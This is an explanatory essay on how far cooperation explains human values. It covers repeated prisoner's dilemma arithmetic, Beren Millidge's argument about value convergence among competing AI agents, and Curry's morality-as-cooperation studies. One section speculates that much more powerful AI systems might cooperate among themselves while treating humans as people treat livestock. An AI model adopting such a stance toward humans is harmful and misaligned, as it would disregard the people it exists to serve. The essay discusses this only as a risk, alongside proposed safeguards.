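# Which parts of human values are not explained by cooperation

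## What does it mean to say that cooperation explains a human value?

Human values are the things that people care about and that guide their choices, such as honesty, fairness, friendship, their children's safety, good music and free time. According to one explanation, these values come from cooperation. People who live together do better when they keep their promises, divide things fairly and punish cheats, so they came to care about doing these things. Some writers go further and expect any other beings that must cooperate to develop much the same values. In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested this about societies of artificial agents, although he attributed play and curiosity to the need to explore. How much the explanation leaves out is disputed. The most likely gaps are taste in art, play, the wish for novelty, boredom, love of one particular person, and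 the importance people attach to conscious experience.

Cooperation means acting together, or holding back from harming one another, so that each party does better than it would alone. Two farmers who bring in each other's harvest cooperate, and so do two armies that spare each other's hospitals. A cooperative norm is a shared rule, backed by approval or sanction, that keeps cooperation going. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes one in the United States Senate, where members help a colleague and expect help in return, on votes and on much else. A value is something a person cares about, whereas a norm can bind someone who does not care about it. A senator, for example, may return favours only because colleagues would otherwise stop doing them.

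A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something a person wants only because it helps to get something else, like a bus ticket. Many things are both, as when someone cooks to have dinner and also for the sake of cooking. Philosophers more often speak of "intrinsic" value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, a glossary entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives "terminal" as another word for it. Much of the philosophical debate about intrinsic value is about what is worth wanting, whereas an explanation by cooperation is about what people do want. Such an explanation could be correct without settling whether people are right to want those things.

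### Why cooperation needs explaining

Cooperation needs explaining even when it leaves everybody better off. The standard demonstration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised around 1950. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect (take advantage of the other or refuse to help). With Axelrod's points, one player's score is as follows.

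| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The player defects | 5 | 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so defecting is better whatever the other does. The other player can reason the same way, and both end up with 1 point when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns defecting would also leave them with less than 3, because 5 and 0 average 2.5.

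The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an everyday version. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off keeping his, and the same holds for Rose, so each ends up with the colour they like less.

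The points stand for whatever each player cares about, which can include other people's welfare, so players can fall into this trap without being greedy. Two charity directors who want no money for themselves can do so if each spends donations on advertising to draw donors away from the other. Axelrod similarly notes that a sister who counts her brother's welfare among her own interests may still have some conflicts with him.

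### When repetition solves the problem

Playing the game many times can change the answer, provided that the players do not know which round will be the last. Suppose they know there will be exactly ten rounds. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth, since no later round could reward it. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Most real dealings, though, have no announced end, and neighbours, colleagues and shopkeepers usually have to allow for meeting again.

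Let *w* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Suppose also that the other player follows a policy of permanent retaliation: cooperate until the first defection, then defect for ever. A player who always cooperates with this opponent can expect

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

A player who defects at once gets 5 points. From then on the opponent always defects, so the best available score is 1 point a round, and the total is

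5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Cooperating does at least as well when 3/(1 − *w*) is no smaller than 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, and so

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At exactly 0.5, the two policies tie at 6 points each. Saving the defection for a later round does not help, because the comparison is the same in every round.

A player who defects gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and then loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). So cooperation holds as long as the players can expect, on average, at least one more round. If the chance of another round is 0.9, steady cooperation earns 30 points and immediate defection earns 14. If the chance is 0.25, cooperation earns 4 and defection about 5.3, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters anyone. Impatience has the same effect as a low chance of meeting again, because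 the calculation is much the same whether *w* stands for the probability of another round or for how much a player values later rewards relative to present ones.

The threshold of 0.5 depends on these points and this form of retaliation. Tit for tat, the policy that won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Because it is more forgiving than permanent retaliation, it is somewhat easier to exploit. A player facing it can alternate between defecting and cooperating, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. When *w* is 0.6, this alternation yields an expected total of about 7.8 points, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation. Cooperating is the best reply to tit for tat only when the chance of another round is higher, at least two thirds.

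Even a high chance of meeting again does not guarantee cooperation. Against someone who always defects, the best reply is to defect as well, however long the game lasts, and many other patterns of play can be stable too. But the result explains how people could come to cooperate without an authority to compel them or any improvement in their characters. Axelrod applies it to Congress. Early observers described its members as treacherous, but reciprocity later became a way of life in the Senate. Meanwhile, the turnover of members at each election fell from about 40 percent in the first forty years of the republic to 20 percent or less, which made it much more likely that two members would deal with each other again. Axelrod thinks this can explain the change without assuming that senators became more honest or generous. The case fits the theory, but other things changed in Washington too,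 and we cannot tell from falling turnover alone which of them mattered.

### What a trait is for, and what its bearer wants

All of this explains conduct, but not yet values. A senator who returns a favour purely in the hope of the next one is cooperating, but values reciprocity only as a means. Explaining why someone holds a value takes a further step, which usually involves evolution or upbringing. A creature that warms to its helpers and resents cheats will often do what benefits it without calculating the benefits. If such creatures prosper, these feelings spread.

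The evolved function of a feeling, meaning the effect that led natural selection to favour it, can differ from what the person who has the feeling wants. Most people like sweet food. The usual explanation is that sugar supplied energy to ancestors who often ran short of it, so those with a taste for it left more descendants. The evolved function of the taste is to supply energy. But someone who stirs a calorie-free sweetener into coffee wants sweetness, not energy, and may have picked the sweetener to avoid the calories.

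So a trait can spread through a species because it is useful, and people can still value it for its own sake. These claims are compatible because the first concerns past causes and the second concerns a present motive. The fact that generosity spread by bringing returns does not mean that generous people secretly want those returns. A trait can serve a function without any motive. Axelrod's analysis covers bacteria, which have no brain and so cannot want anything, but which respond to their chemical surroundings in ways that depend on what neighbouring organisms do.

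### Origin, convergence and content

"Cooperation explains this value" may therefore be a claim about origin, that humans came to have the value because it helped them cooperate. It may also be a claim about convergence, that other cooperators would come to have the value too, or about content, meaning what exactly people value when they hold it.

All of these claims are at least plausible for promise-keeping. People who kept their word made better partners, and it is hard to see how any agents could manage long-term deals without some similar rule. Keeping one's word to others is also itself a way of cooperating. An example like this makes it easy to treat the claims as one.

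Friendship shows how these claims differ. For the sake of argument, we can assume the claim about origin is true, and that humans form friendships because those who had friends got help when they were in trouble and gave it in return. Millidge holds something close to this, and it is a reasonable hypothesis.

Other cooperators would not necessarily have friends. During the First World War, small units that faced each other across the same trenches for long periods often defied their commanders' orders and refrained from shooting to kill, as long as the other side did the same. Axelrod cites an estimate that this happened in about a third of the tours that British divisions spent in the trenches, and he concludes that friendship is "hardly necessary" for cooperation. The soldiers had a good chance of meeting again and a way to retaliate, which is what the arithmetic of cooperation requires.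 Beings with reliable memories and enforceable contracts might cooperate using those alone. They might also develop attachments, which the trench case doesn't rule out, because it shows only that cooperation does not require friendship. Whether other cooperators would have friends anyway depends on what else they are like, and a claim that they would needs separate evidence.

The claim about content can fail as well. Suppose a woman visits an old friend every day in the last week of his life. He will almost certainly never be able to return the favour, so if she wanted a partner for exchanging favours, she would have reason to stop. She wants to be with him and to make the week easier for him. Her loyalty may also earn her a good name among the neighbours, who will be readier to help her later. Such benefits may well be part of why humans came to behave this way, but that would explain the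 origin of her concern for him without making her good name the thing she cares about.

Reciprocity still matters in friendship. Most people would eventually drop a friend who took every favour and never returned one, and a friendship in which only one side cared would hardly be a friendship. So cooperation can supply part of a value's content without supplying all of it. In friendship, it may set some of the conditions on which people stay friends without determining what they enjoy in each other.

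Cooperating species can also converge on a value for reasons unrelated to cooperation. They would all want food, for example, because animals need energy whether they live in groups or alone. Finding a value in every cooperating species is therefore weak evidence that cooperation produced it, unless solitary species lack it.

### Values outside cooperation

A value can lie outside cooperation without being selfish or opposed to it. Players in the prisoner's dilemma can only cooperate or defect, but most of what people do with a free evening is neither. A man who goes out to look at the stars isn't helping or cheating anyone, and his reasons for liking it don't depend on whether his neighbours approve of it or find it odd.

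Some values outside cooperation are plainly unselfish. A person who nurses an injured bird and lets it go gets nothing back from the bird, and may want nothing from anyone else. This is kindness, but it is not cooperation under the definition above, because only the bird is better off. Cooperation is also not always admirable. Two firms that jointly keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense, and Axelrod observes that most forms of corruption are cooperation from the participants' point of view.

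Cooperation also does not explain a value merely because people pursue it together. A group of stargazers might pool their money for a telescope, draw up a rota and fine members who leave the lens cap off. Cooperation explains how they got the telescope, and the rota and fines are ordinary cooperative norms. Why they wanted to look at the sky is a separate question.

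## Who argues that cooperation leads to human values, and how does the argument go?

Millidge gave his talk at a San Diego workshop on the world after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He asked whether human values could survive among huge numbers of competing AI systems. He takes the pessimistic answer from Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch". AI systems can copy themselves quickly, so their numbers may grow until resources barely support them. A system that spends resources on kindness then has less to spend on copying itself than a rival that doesn't, and eventually only the rivals are left.

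Millidge's reply begins with plankton, which live on sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. They compete fiercely, yet no single best species has replaced the rest. Energy that an organism spends on one ability is not available for another, so no species can be best at everything. Once a species becomes common, others also gain by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. This is good evidence that harsh competition need not make everything alike, but not that values survive, because plankton presumably have none, as Millidge says himself, and competitors can differ in many ways while all being ruthless.

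So the argument has to rely on the example of humans. They evolved under scarcity and value kindness, so competition does not always destroy such values. One could answer that kindness developed in easier periods, when people had slack, meaning more resources than they needed to survive. Millidge thinks that slack mostly produces random drift, and that competition itself produced the kindness.

### The argument in five steps

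1. Natural selection under scarcity built human drives and abilities.
2. People who form a group can defeat people who fight alone, so competition favours those who are able to cooperate.
3. A group lasts only if it can deal with members who take advantage of it. Affection and friendship keep partners together, while anger and envy lead people to punish anyone who takes too much.
4. Culture turns these drives into ideas that people can teach, such as kindness, duty and justice, and into political systems such as liberalism.
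5. Other populations of competing agents would face the same problems, so they would probably arrive at something similar.

Steps 1 to 4 are about the origin of human values. Step 5 is about convergence, and Millidge states it more cautiously, with "maybe" or "probably".

Anger has a clear role in step 3. Suppose ten neighbours take turns to guard their fields at night, and one of them sleeps through his turn. His crops are as safe as anyone's, since the other nine still keep watch. Whoever confronts him risks a quarrel, while all ten share the benefit. A neighbour who considered only her own interests might leave it to someone else, but an angry one confronts him anyway. The case for envy is weaker. Millidge values it because it stops any one agent from becoming too powerful for the others to restrain. But people also envy talented colleagues who have taken nothing from them, and this envy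 can break up a useful partnership.

For step 4, Millidge describes two ways in which people learn. In reinforcement learning, rewards and penalties such as food and pain shape what a creature does. In unsupervised learning, the creature picks up patterns from what it sees and hears, without a reward for each one. Culture supplies far more information than pleasure and pain, so people learn most of their abstract values from it, and each generation refines them. Millidge thinks that even utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most welfare, developed to help societies cooperate.

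The argument fits liberalism better than utilitarianism. People who disagree about religion can trade and live under the same laws if they agree to keep religion out of both, and Millidge notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But many utilitarians give weight to the suffering of animals, which cannot reciprocate. A theory may begin with rules that help people live together, and its followers may then extend it to creatures that never took part in that cooperation.

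### How far the evidence supports convergence

Millidge supports step 5 by observing that many animals, including pets, show something like affection and friendship, and that cooperation has evolved independently many times.

Pets are weak evidence that cooperative species converge on affection. Dogs and humans are both mammals, so they may have inherited similar feelings from a common ancestor. People have also bred dogs for friendliness over thousands of years. The independent origins of cooperation are better evidence, but they show only that cooperation recurs. Ants divide up work and defend their nest together but, as far as anyone knows, feel no affection for each other. Finding affection in cooperative species whose ancestors lacked it would support the claim.

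AI systems could also come to have human values by learning them from us. Millidge argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, understand abstract human values well because human writing is full of them. That may help people who want AI systems to behave well, but a system that learned kindness from novels and advice columns would tell us little about what a population of agents would develop without us.

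Cooperation plays no part in Millidge's account of play and curiosity, which he calls "very simple exploration drives". A creature that learns from rewards has to try unfamiliar things now and then, or it will keep repeating the first thing that worked. A solitary animal looking for food has this problem as much as a sociable one does. In his talk, Millidge explains both cooperation and exploration as separate results of competition.

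### The six conditions

Millidge does not expect cooperative values to evolve everywhere. He gives six conditions for them, and losing each one would have a different effect.

| Condition | What he expects without it |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | The strongest agent does as it likes, and nothing keeps its values in check |
| Dealings from which both sides can gain | Cooperation is no longer worth anything |
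| Defection that is possible but policed | Where nobody can defect, cooperation continues, but many of the values that guard against cheating disappear |
| Memory and reputation | Agents that never meet again do best to defect |
| Communication | Cooperation and shared values become hard to sustain on a large scale |
| Limited computation | Agents work out when to cooperate, case by case, and have no real values |

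The condition of equal power does not have to hold exactly. Millidge distinguishes an agent that is more powerful than any other single agent from one that is more powerful than all the others combined. An agent with ten times the strength of any rival still has reason to keep its promises if twenty of those rivals can combine against it. The condition fails completely only when no coalition could stop the agent.

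He worries that AI systems with a single long-term goal would have less to gain from cooperating with each other. If one cares only about paper clips and another only about staplers, they have less to trade than two people who each want many things at different times. They would still have a reason to cooperate, because fighting uses up metal that both want, and splitting the supply could leave each with more.

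Memory and policing can partly make up for each other, which a small change to the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose that the victim of a defection recognises it only with probability *p*, and otherwise puts the loss down to bad luck and goes on cooperating. Once the victim recognises a defection, permanent retaliation follows. With Axelrod's points, and with *w* again as the chance of another round, a player who defects in every round can expect a total *D*, where

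*D* = 5 + *w*[*p*/(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*D*].

The first term in the bracket is what the player earns under retaliation, at 1 point a round. The second is the value of being able to carry on undetected. Steady cooperation still earns 3/(1 − *w*), and comparing the two gives a simple rule. Cooperation does at least as well when

*w*(1 + *p*) ≥ 1.

If *p* is 1, this is the familiar threshold of 0.5. If *w* is 0.6, the victim has to recognise at least two defections in three. If *w* is 0.9, one in nine is enough. Neighbours who expect to deal with each other for decades can therefore afford to miss a good deal of cheating, whereas strangers passing through need to watch each other closely. (Millidge calls a forgiving version of tit for tat the "optimal" strategy for repeated games, which goes too far, because no strategy is best against every opponent.)

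The conditions on defection and computation are the most revealing, because losing them need not reduce cooperation. Millidge thinks AI systems might remember everything, pass their internal states directly to one another and read one another's thoughts, which might let them cooperate much better than humans do. But he says that in such a world "a lot of our human values kind of disappear, although maybe this is good". If no one could lie, people would have no use for a reputation for honesty and no reason to admire someone for telling an awkward truth.

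Unlimited computation would have a similar effect. He regards a rule such as "thou shalt not steal" as a summary of many calculations, most of which come out against stealing because others would retaliate. An agent that could do the whole calculation each time would not need the summary. It might never find a good moment to defect, and its society might look quite civilised, but on his account the agent would have no values in the sense moral philosophers usually mean. So a population that cooperates well may not have anything like human values, because some of what makes cooperation easier also removes the reasons for having them.

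### Caring about a friend, and being in the habit of helping

The condition on computation treats values as rules of thumb. In comments on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, beren (Millidge's username) calls such rules "amortised", meaning that a system has done the computation in advance and now reuses the result. He contrasts them with direct optimisation, in which a system searches for the best action when it needs to act. Programs like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, do both. They use learned rules of thumb to pick out promising moves, search through where those moves lead, and use the results to improve the rules.

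But following a rule of thumb for cooperating is not the same as caring about someone. Suppose a café owner gives free coffee to the baker next door because he lends her flour when she runs out. She does this for ten years, until she no longer thinks about it, and in all that time nobody watching could tell whether she is fond of him. Then the bakery closes, and within about a month she has stopped wondering whether he wants a coffee. If she had been fond of him, she would have asked where he was going and whether he had found work.

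Her habit also differs only in timing from that of an owner who works out every morning whether the free coffee pays. Both owners would drop the baker once he stopped being useful, but the calculating owner would do it sooner.

This is a problem for the idea that only enormous computing power would make values unnecessary. People give up habits with very little thought, such as when a road closes or a shop moves. If friendship were a habit like these, it would already be fragile in ordinary people. If people instead care about their friends for their friends' own sake, being better at calculation would not make them stop caring, but would help them choose presents and notice when a friend was in trouble.

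An evolutionary explanation avoids this difficulty, because a feeling can spread through the benefits it brings even if nobody calculates them. People who evolved to care about their friends could not easily stop when a particular friendship no longer benefited them. Millidge's description of affection as a basic drive fits this explanation well.

In the LessWrong comments, beren suggests that people follow moral ideals less reliably than they eat because the brain has no built-in drive for morality or empathy comparable to hunger. Instead, people learn these things from culture or extend them from more basic rewards. If that is right, a moral value might be easier to lose than a taste for sugar. But people can still hold learned values for their own sake, so whether a value comes from genes or upbringing doesn't determine whether someone would drop it when it stopped benefiting them. For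 example, a child can learn from her father to love a football club and still love it after thirty years of mostly losing.

The objection is harder to answer for convergence. The soldiers in the trenches cooperated without friendship, and other agents might do so by habit or calculation alone. Millidge observes in the same comments that evolution gave animals selfish drives for survival and reproduction, and that AI systems do not have to have them. The same could be true of affection, which evolution gave to mammals. A different process of selection or design might solve the same problem without it.

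### Who would be included

Competition can produce good things without doing so reliably, and Millidge's conditions already allow for this. The argument also doesn't guarantee that humans would be among the cooperators. Farmers, lorry drivers and supermarkets keep their agreements with one another in order to sell chickens, but the chickens don't benefit, because they can't refuse and have nothing to offer that people can't simply take. If AI systems became much more powerful than humans, they might deal honestly with one another and still treat us the way people treat chickens.

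Millidge is aware of the danger. He describes humans in a society of AI systems as "sitting on the sidelines", too slow to take part in conversations that no longer use language. His suggestions, which he presents as preliminary, include connecting human brains to computers so that people can join in, and giving as many AI systems as possible values that overlap with ours, in the hope that they will band together against any that turn out badly. These precautions are sensible, but they would hardly be necessary if competition between AI systems could be trusted to produce human values whatever the systems valued at the start.

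So he claims less than his list of universal drives might suggest. Competition often leads to cooperation, and in our ancestors it led to feelings and ideals we are glad to have. Other agents may develop some of these under similar conditions, but they may also cooperate without us or come to value things we would not recognise as good.

### Reasoning, imitation and recruitment

Shared values could also come from reasoning. Immanuel Kant proposed testing a rule by asking whether one could will that everybody follow it. A rule that allows people to break promises whenever it suits them fails, because if everybody followed it, nobody would rely on promises and making one would be pointless. Agents could work this out even if their ancestors had never struggled for food, so convergence through reasoning would depend less on history than convergence through natural selection.

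But reasoning of this kind settles fewer questions. Everyone could follow a rule of listening to jazz in the evening or a rule of listening to something else, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. People can also see the point of a rule without caring about it. For example, a man may agree that promising would collapse if everybody cheated and still break a promise to his landlord because he is moving abroad.

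Societies can also imitate the institutions of a successful neighbour, so a useful norm can spread without the societies that lacked it dying out. Imitation is much faster than genetic change but less selective, because people often cannot tell which of their neighbour's customs made it successful. When Japan modernised in the late nineteenth century, its government adopted European legal codes and dressed its officials in European clothes. The legal codes may well have helped strangers to do business, but it is less clear how the clothes helped people to cooperate. If values spread like this, finding the same value in two successful societies does not show that it helped either of them to cooperate.

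Millidge suggests that values may also spread because they attract members. He imagines minds merging into larger ones. A mind devoted to paper clips would have little to offer anyone who did not care about paper clips, whereas one whose values many others could accept might keep growing. He thinks liberalism has worked this way, by letting people live more or less as they like within broad limits.

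Recruitment favours values that very different members can accept, which may not be the ones they care about most. Twelve friends choosing a restaurant often end up at one that is nobody's favourite because it has something each of them can eat. A large coalition might similarly settle on tolerance and fair dealing, but this would not explain its members' taste in music.

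## How much of human morality does cooperation explain?

Moral values are the human values that cooperation seems most likely to explain, because rules about promises, theft and fairness are mostly about how people treat one another. In *Morality as Cooperation* (2016), Oliver Scott Curry argued that all of morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. Some of these solutions are evolved feelings, and others are customs or institutions. Because there are several problems of cooperation, he expects several kinds of moral value.

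### Seven problems and seven values

| Problem | Solution | Moral value |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives share genes, so evolution favours helping them | Caring for children and other kin | Family |
| People gain by acting together but have to agree on how | Forming groups and following local conventions | Group loyalty |
| A partner can take a favour and give nothing back | Returning favours, punishing cheats, making amends | Reciprocity |
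| A fight would hurt both sides, and neither knows who would win | Displaying strength and courage | Heroism |
| A fight would hurt both sides, and one is clearly stronger | Giving way | Deference |
| Two parties claim something that they could divide | Splitting it or compromising | Fairness |
| Two parties want something that one of them already holds | Leaving it with the holder | Property |

Heroism and deference can benefit both sides of a conflict, though they look least like cooperation. Suppose two men want a field worth 4 points to either of them, and whoever loses a fight over it would lose 10 points through injury. If they fight without knowing who is stronger, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, an average loss of 3. If they first show what they can do and the weaker man gives way, one gains 4 and the other gets nothing, an average gain of 2. The weaker man is also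 better off giving way, because he gets nothing instead of losing 10.

This notion of cooperation is broad enough to include a tenant's deference to his landlord, even if the tenant might describe it as giving in. The theory also ties a fair share to bargaining power, meaning how much a party can gain or withhold by refusing a deal. Two equally powerful claimants would split a harvest equally, but a much weaker one could expect less.

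### The evidence from 60 societies

The theory predicts that people everywhere regard these seven kinds of behaviour as morally good. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested this on a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions, drawn from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies (detailed accounts of how particular societies live). The sample includes only societies with at least 1,200 pages of reliable material and a trained ethnographer who stayed for more than a year and knew the language.

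They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from the archive. Two of them read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs the first two had picked out, and the three settled all their disagreements by discussion. This left 962 moral judgements from 761 paragraphs, and 961 of them judged the behaviour to be good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admired open theft as a sign that the thief was not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk presented respect for property as good.

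This is strong evidence against the view that moral codes have nothing in common, although 961 out of 962 makes the agreement look more complete than it was. The readers could count a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, so some of the positive judgements may reflect an ethnographer's choice of words. English words such as "theft" and "cowardice" already express disapproval, so an ethnographer who saw people take things without anyone minding might well have called it something else.

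The amount of evidence varies too. Curry and colleagues found approval of respect for property in 54 societies but approval of fair division in only nine, partly because they left out general sharing and counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute. Even if one society in four disapproved of dividing things fairly, nine societies picked at random would all approve about 7.5 percent of the time. For property, the same calculation gives a firmer result. If only one society in twenty disapproved of respecting it, a random 54 would include at least one of them about 94 percent of the time. (Both figures assume that an ethnographer would have recorded the disapproval.)

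Societies that share all seven values can still disagree about what to do. In a comment printed with the 2019 study, the philosopher David Wong recalls Confucius's view that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both philosophers valued family and disapproved of theft, but they ranked these values differently. The study recorded only whether a value was present, so it could not measure such rankings, though its authors had the impression that the rankings varied a good deal.

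People who share a value can still disagree about what it requires. In another comment, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. That player thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought equal shares fairer. Curry and colleagues reply that their theory expects people to prefer whichever cooperative arrangement benefits them most. That may well be true, but then the need to cooperate can explain why the players want a rule without explaining which rule they will adopt.

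### Counting words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used software to extend the search to 256 societies. They compiled lists of words and phrases for each value and its violation, such as "kept her promise" for reciprocity and "play favorites" for unfairness. The software calculated what share of the words in each of 9,653 paragraphs came from each list.

To see how well this worked, they compared the results with the earlier hand coding. The table shows the share of societies in which each method detected each value.

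| Value | 60 societies, by hand | Same 60, by software | All 256, by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Group loyalty | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Heroism | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The software usually flagged too many paragraphs. In the paragraphs that both methods covered, human readers had found family values in 138. The software flagged 579, only 110 of them correctly, so about four in five of its detections were false alarms. The comparison is looser for heroism, because the word list included generosity and the earlier readers had looked only for bravery.

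Alfano and colleagues argue that the software probably overestimates by a similar amount everywhere, because the word counts in the other 196 societies resemble those in the original 60. If so, the values are about equally common in both groups. That is a reasonable guess, but similar counts could include different numbers of false alarms, and nobody had coded the additional societies by hand. The software also could not tell approval from disapproval. A paragraph praising people who help their families would score the same as one condemning them, so the larger study is better evidence that these subjects come up worldwide than that people everywhere agree about them.

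Alfano and colleagues also read some of the passages and found apparent exceptions. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and that their heroes are healers. Another reported that Pashtun families encouraged children to steal as a mark of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues think such cases show values competing with one another. This explanation fits the thefts well, since people admired the thieves for their daring. It is less convincing for the !Kung. A violent man may endanger a small band, so group harmony could outweigh courage in battle, but the two values compete only if the !Kung give such courage some weight, and the ethnographer reported that they give it none.

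Later work has mostly refined the measuring tools. In *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, Malik, Youk and colleagues replaced the experts' word lists with one based on annotations by many ordinary readers. Researchers also use a questionnaire to test whether people's moral views divide into the seven kinds. According to *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey*, the original research found that this division fit well with people's answers about which considerations are morally relevant, but not with their actual moral judgements.

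### What else people moralise

All these studies looked for seven kinds of behaviour chosen in advance on the basis of the theory. As the psychologist Paul Bloom points out in his comment on the 2019 study, finding that people approve of these behaviours does not show that they approve of nothing else. In that study, only 761 of the 3,460 paragraphs, or 22 percent, contained a judgement about any of the seven. Many of the others may have contained no moral judgement, but nobody counted how many did. The study also mentions moral views on laziness, honesty, chastity, hospitality, gossip and what the gods expect.

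One remedy is to start with the moral rules and work out the categories afterwards. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* (2025) did this with lists of acts that people believed the gods would punish. The lists came from ancient Mesopotamia, Egypt and Israel and from more recent ethnographies. AI models proposed general categories for the acts, and human respondents and other AI models compared these with existing frameworks. The new categories did well enough that the researchers concluded the method was workable. The method can find values that no theory predicted, although a list of offences against gods probably contains more ritual than everyday morality does. Researchers would still have to check whether cooperation explains each category.

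Bloom also asks why people regard cooperation as a duty rather than just something they like, such as ice cream. Curry and colleagues answer that cooperation depends on what other people do. A woman can enjoy ice cream whether or not her neighbour does, but she needs her neighbour to keep his promises, so she has a reason to appeal to a standard that binds them both. This is a good answer for promises, but people also demand that others obey rules about food and sex that seem to make no difference to anyone else, and those rules are harder for the theory to explain.

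### Purity and harmless pleasures

Moral foundations theory, the best-known rival to Curry's theory, treats purity as a basic moral concern that evolved from disgust at disease and filth. Curry and colleagues predict instead that disgust becomes a moral matter only when avoiding something solves a problem of cooperation. For example, people have rules about corpses because a rotting body can infect the neighbours.

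They deal with much of sexual morality in a similar way. Infidelity breaks an agreement, and seducing someone's partner resembles theft. But they suggest that masturbation and sex with animals imply an inability to attract a mate. That might explain why a man would be embarrassed if others found out, but not why they would think he had done something wrong. Bloom finds it "hardly plausible" that people outraged by a man having sex with a pig are upset because he is a bad cooperator.

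Smith and Kurzban cite the Hindu prohibition on killing cows as a moral rule that has nothing to do with cooperation. Curry and colleagues reply that people may see cows as family, as symbols of the group, as deserving gratitude or as signs of wealth. Any of these could be right. But a theory that can explain one rule in four ways could probably have explained the opposite rule too, and Curry and colleagues offer no evidence for choosing among the four.

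Léo Fitouchi, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard give a more developed reply in *Moral disciplining* (2023). Cheating usually brings immediate benefits, whereas the benefits of cooperation come later, so they argue that cooperating takes self-control. In their account, people believe that drink, gluttony and lust weaken self-control, and expect a person who gives in to them to become less trustworthy. People therefore condemn such pleasures even when nobody is harmed, and admire fasting and sobriety as training for self-control.

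The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why one person's self-control could matter to others. A player who values future rewards less than present ones has reason to cooperate if the chance of another round, multiplied by the weight he gives to its rewards, is above the threshold of 0.5. Suppose two neighbours have a 0.8 chance of dealing with each other again. For a patient neighbour, who counts a point in the next round as worth 0.9 of a point now, the result is 0.72, so he has reason to cooperate. If drinking makes him count it as only half a point, the result falls to 0.4 and he does better by cheating. The people he deals with would then have a reason to care how much he drinks at home.

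This account explains some things that disgust does not, such as why strict moralists disapprove of wild dancing, which few people find disgusting. It is worse at explaining rules that single out one thing among many. Giving up pork takes about as much self-control as giving up mutton, so the need for discipline cannot explain why a religion forbids only pork. Curry's suggestion about group symbols could explain such rules, since a shared diet shows who belongs to the group.

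Even then, cooperation would explain the rule's origin better than its content. A woman who refuses pork while traveling alone abroad may be obeying God or may find the idea of eating it revolting, and neither motive is about being a reliable partner. The account also gives little reason to expect other cooperators to have such rules. Agents without bodily appetites would have no use for a rule against gluttony, even if they depended heavily on one another.

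### Animals and people who cannot repay

Many people think it wrong to torment a dog or to abandon someone too disabled to do anything in return. The second judgment has a straightforward cooperative explanation. Anyone can have an accident, so a rule that the healthy must look after the helpless works like insurance, and people who are well today have a reason to support it. This explanation does not extend to the dog, because a rule against tormenting dogs does not insure people against anything that could happen to them.

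A defender of the theory can appeal to reputation instead. The way a man treats an animal that cannot retaliate may show how he would treat a business partner who could not check up on him. If people prefer partners who are kind to animals, kindness to animals brings rewards, and the feelings behind it can spread. This may be the best explanation based on cooperation, and it doesn't require anyone to be kind for show.

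But this explanation works only if kindness to animals and kindness to partners come from the same trait. Otherwise, we could learn nothing about how a man does business from how he treats his dog. The obvious candidate is sympathy, a readiness to be moved by suffering whoever the sufferer is. The Morality-as-Cooperation Lab's *About the Lab* lists sympathy among the moral values that Curry's framework has yet to explain, along with honesty, purity and liberty. LSE's *Morality as Cooperation*, the project's page at the London School of Economics, likewise leaves environmental ethics to future work. Reputation could still explain why sympathy benefited people once they had it, and perhaps why it grew stronger. But a sympathetic person cares about the dog itself, and if the dog has a claim on us, that claim cannot rest on bargaining power.

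### Impartial altruism

Some people go further and try to help whoever needs it most, even when they could have spent the money on their families. Bloom mentions utilitarian friends who argue that kinship has no special moral weight. Curry and colleagues answer that they looked for societies with such views and found none, so people like Bloom's friends are probably outliers. Curry and colleagues also wonder whether impartial moralities are attempts to invent new morals that will fail because they are unstable.

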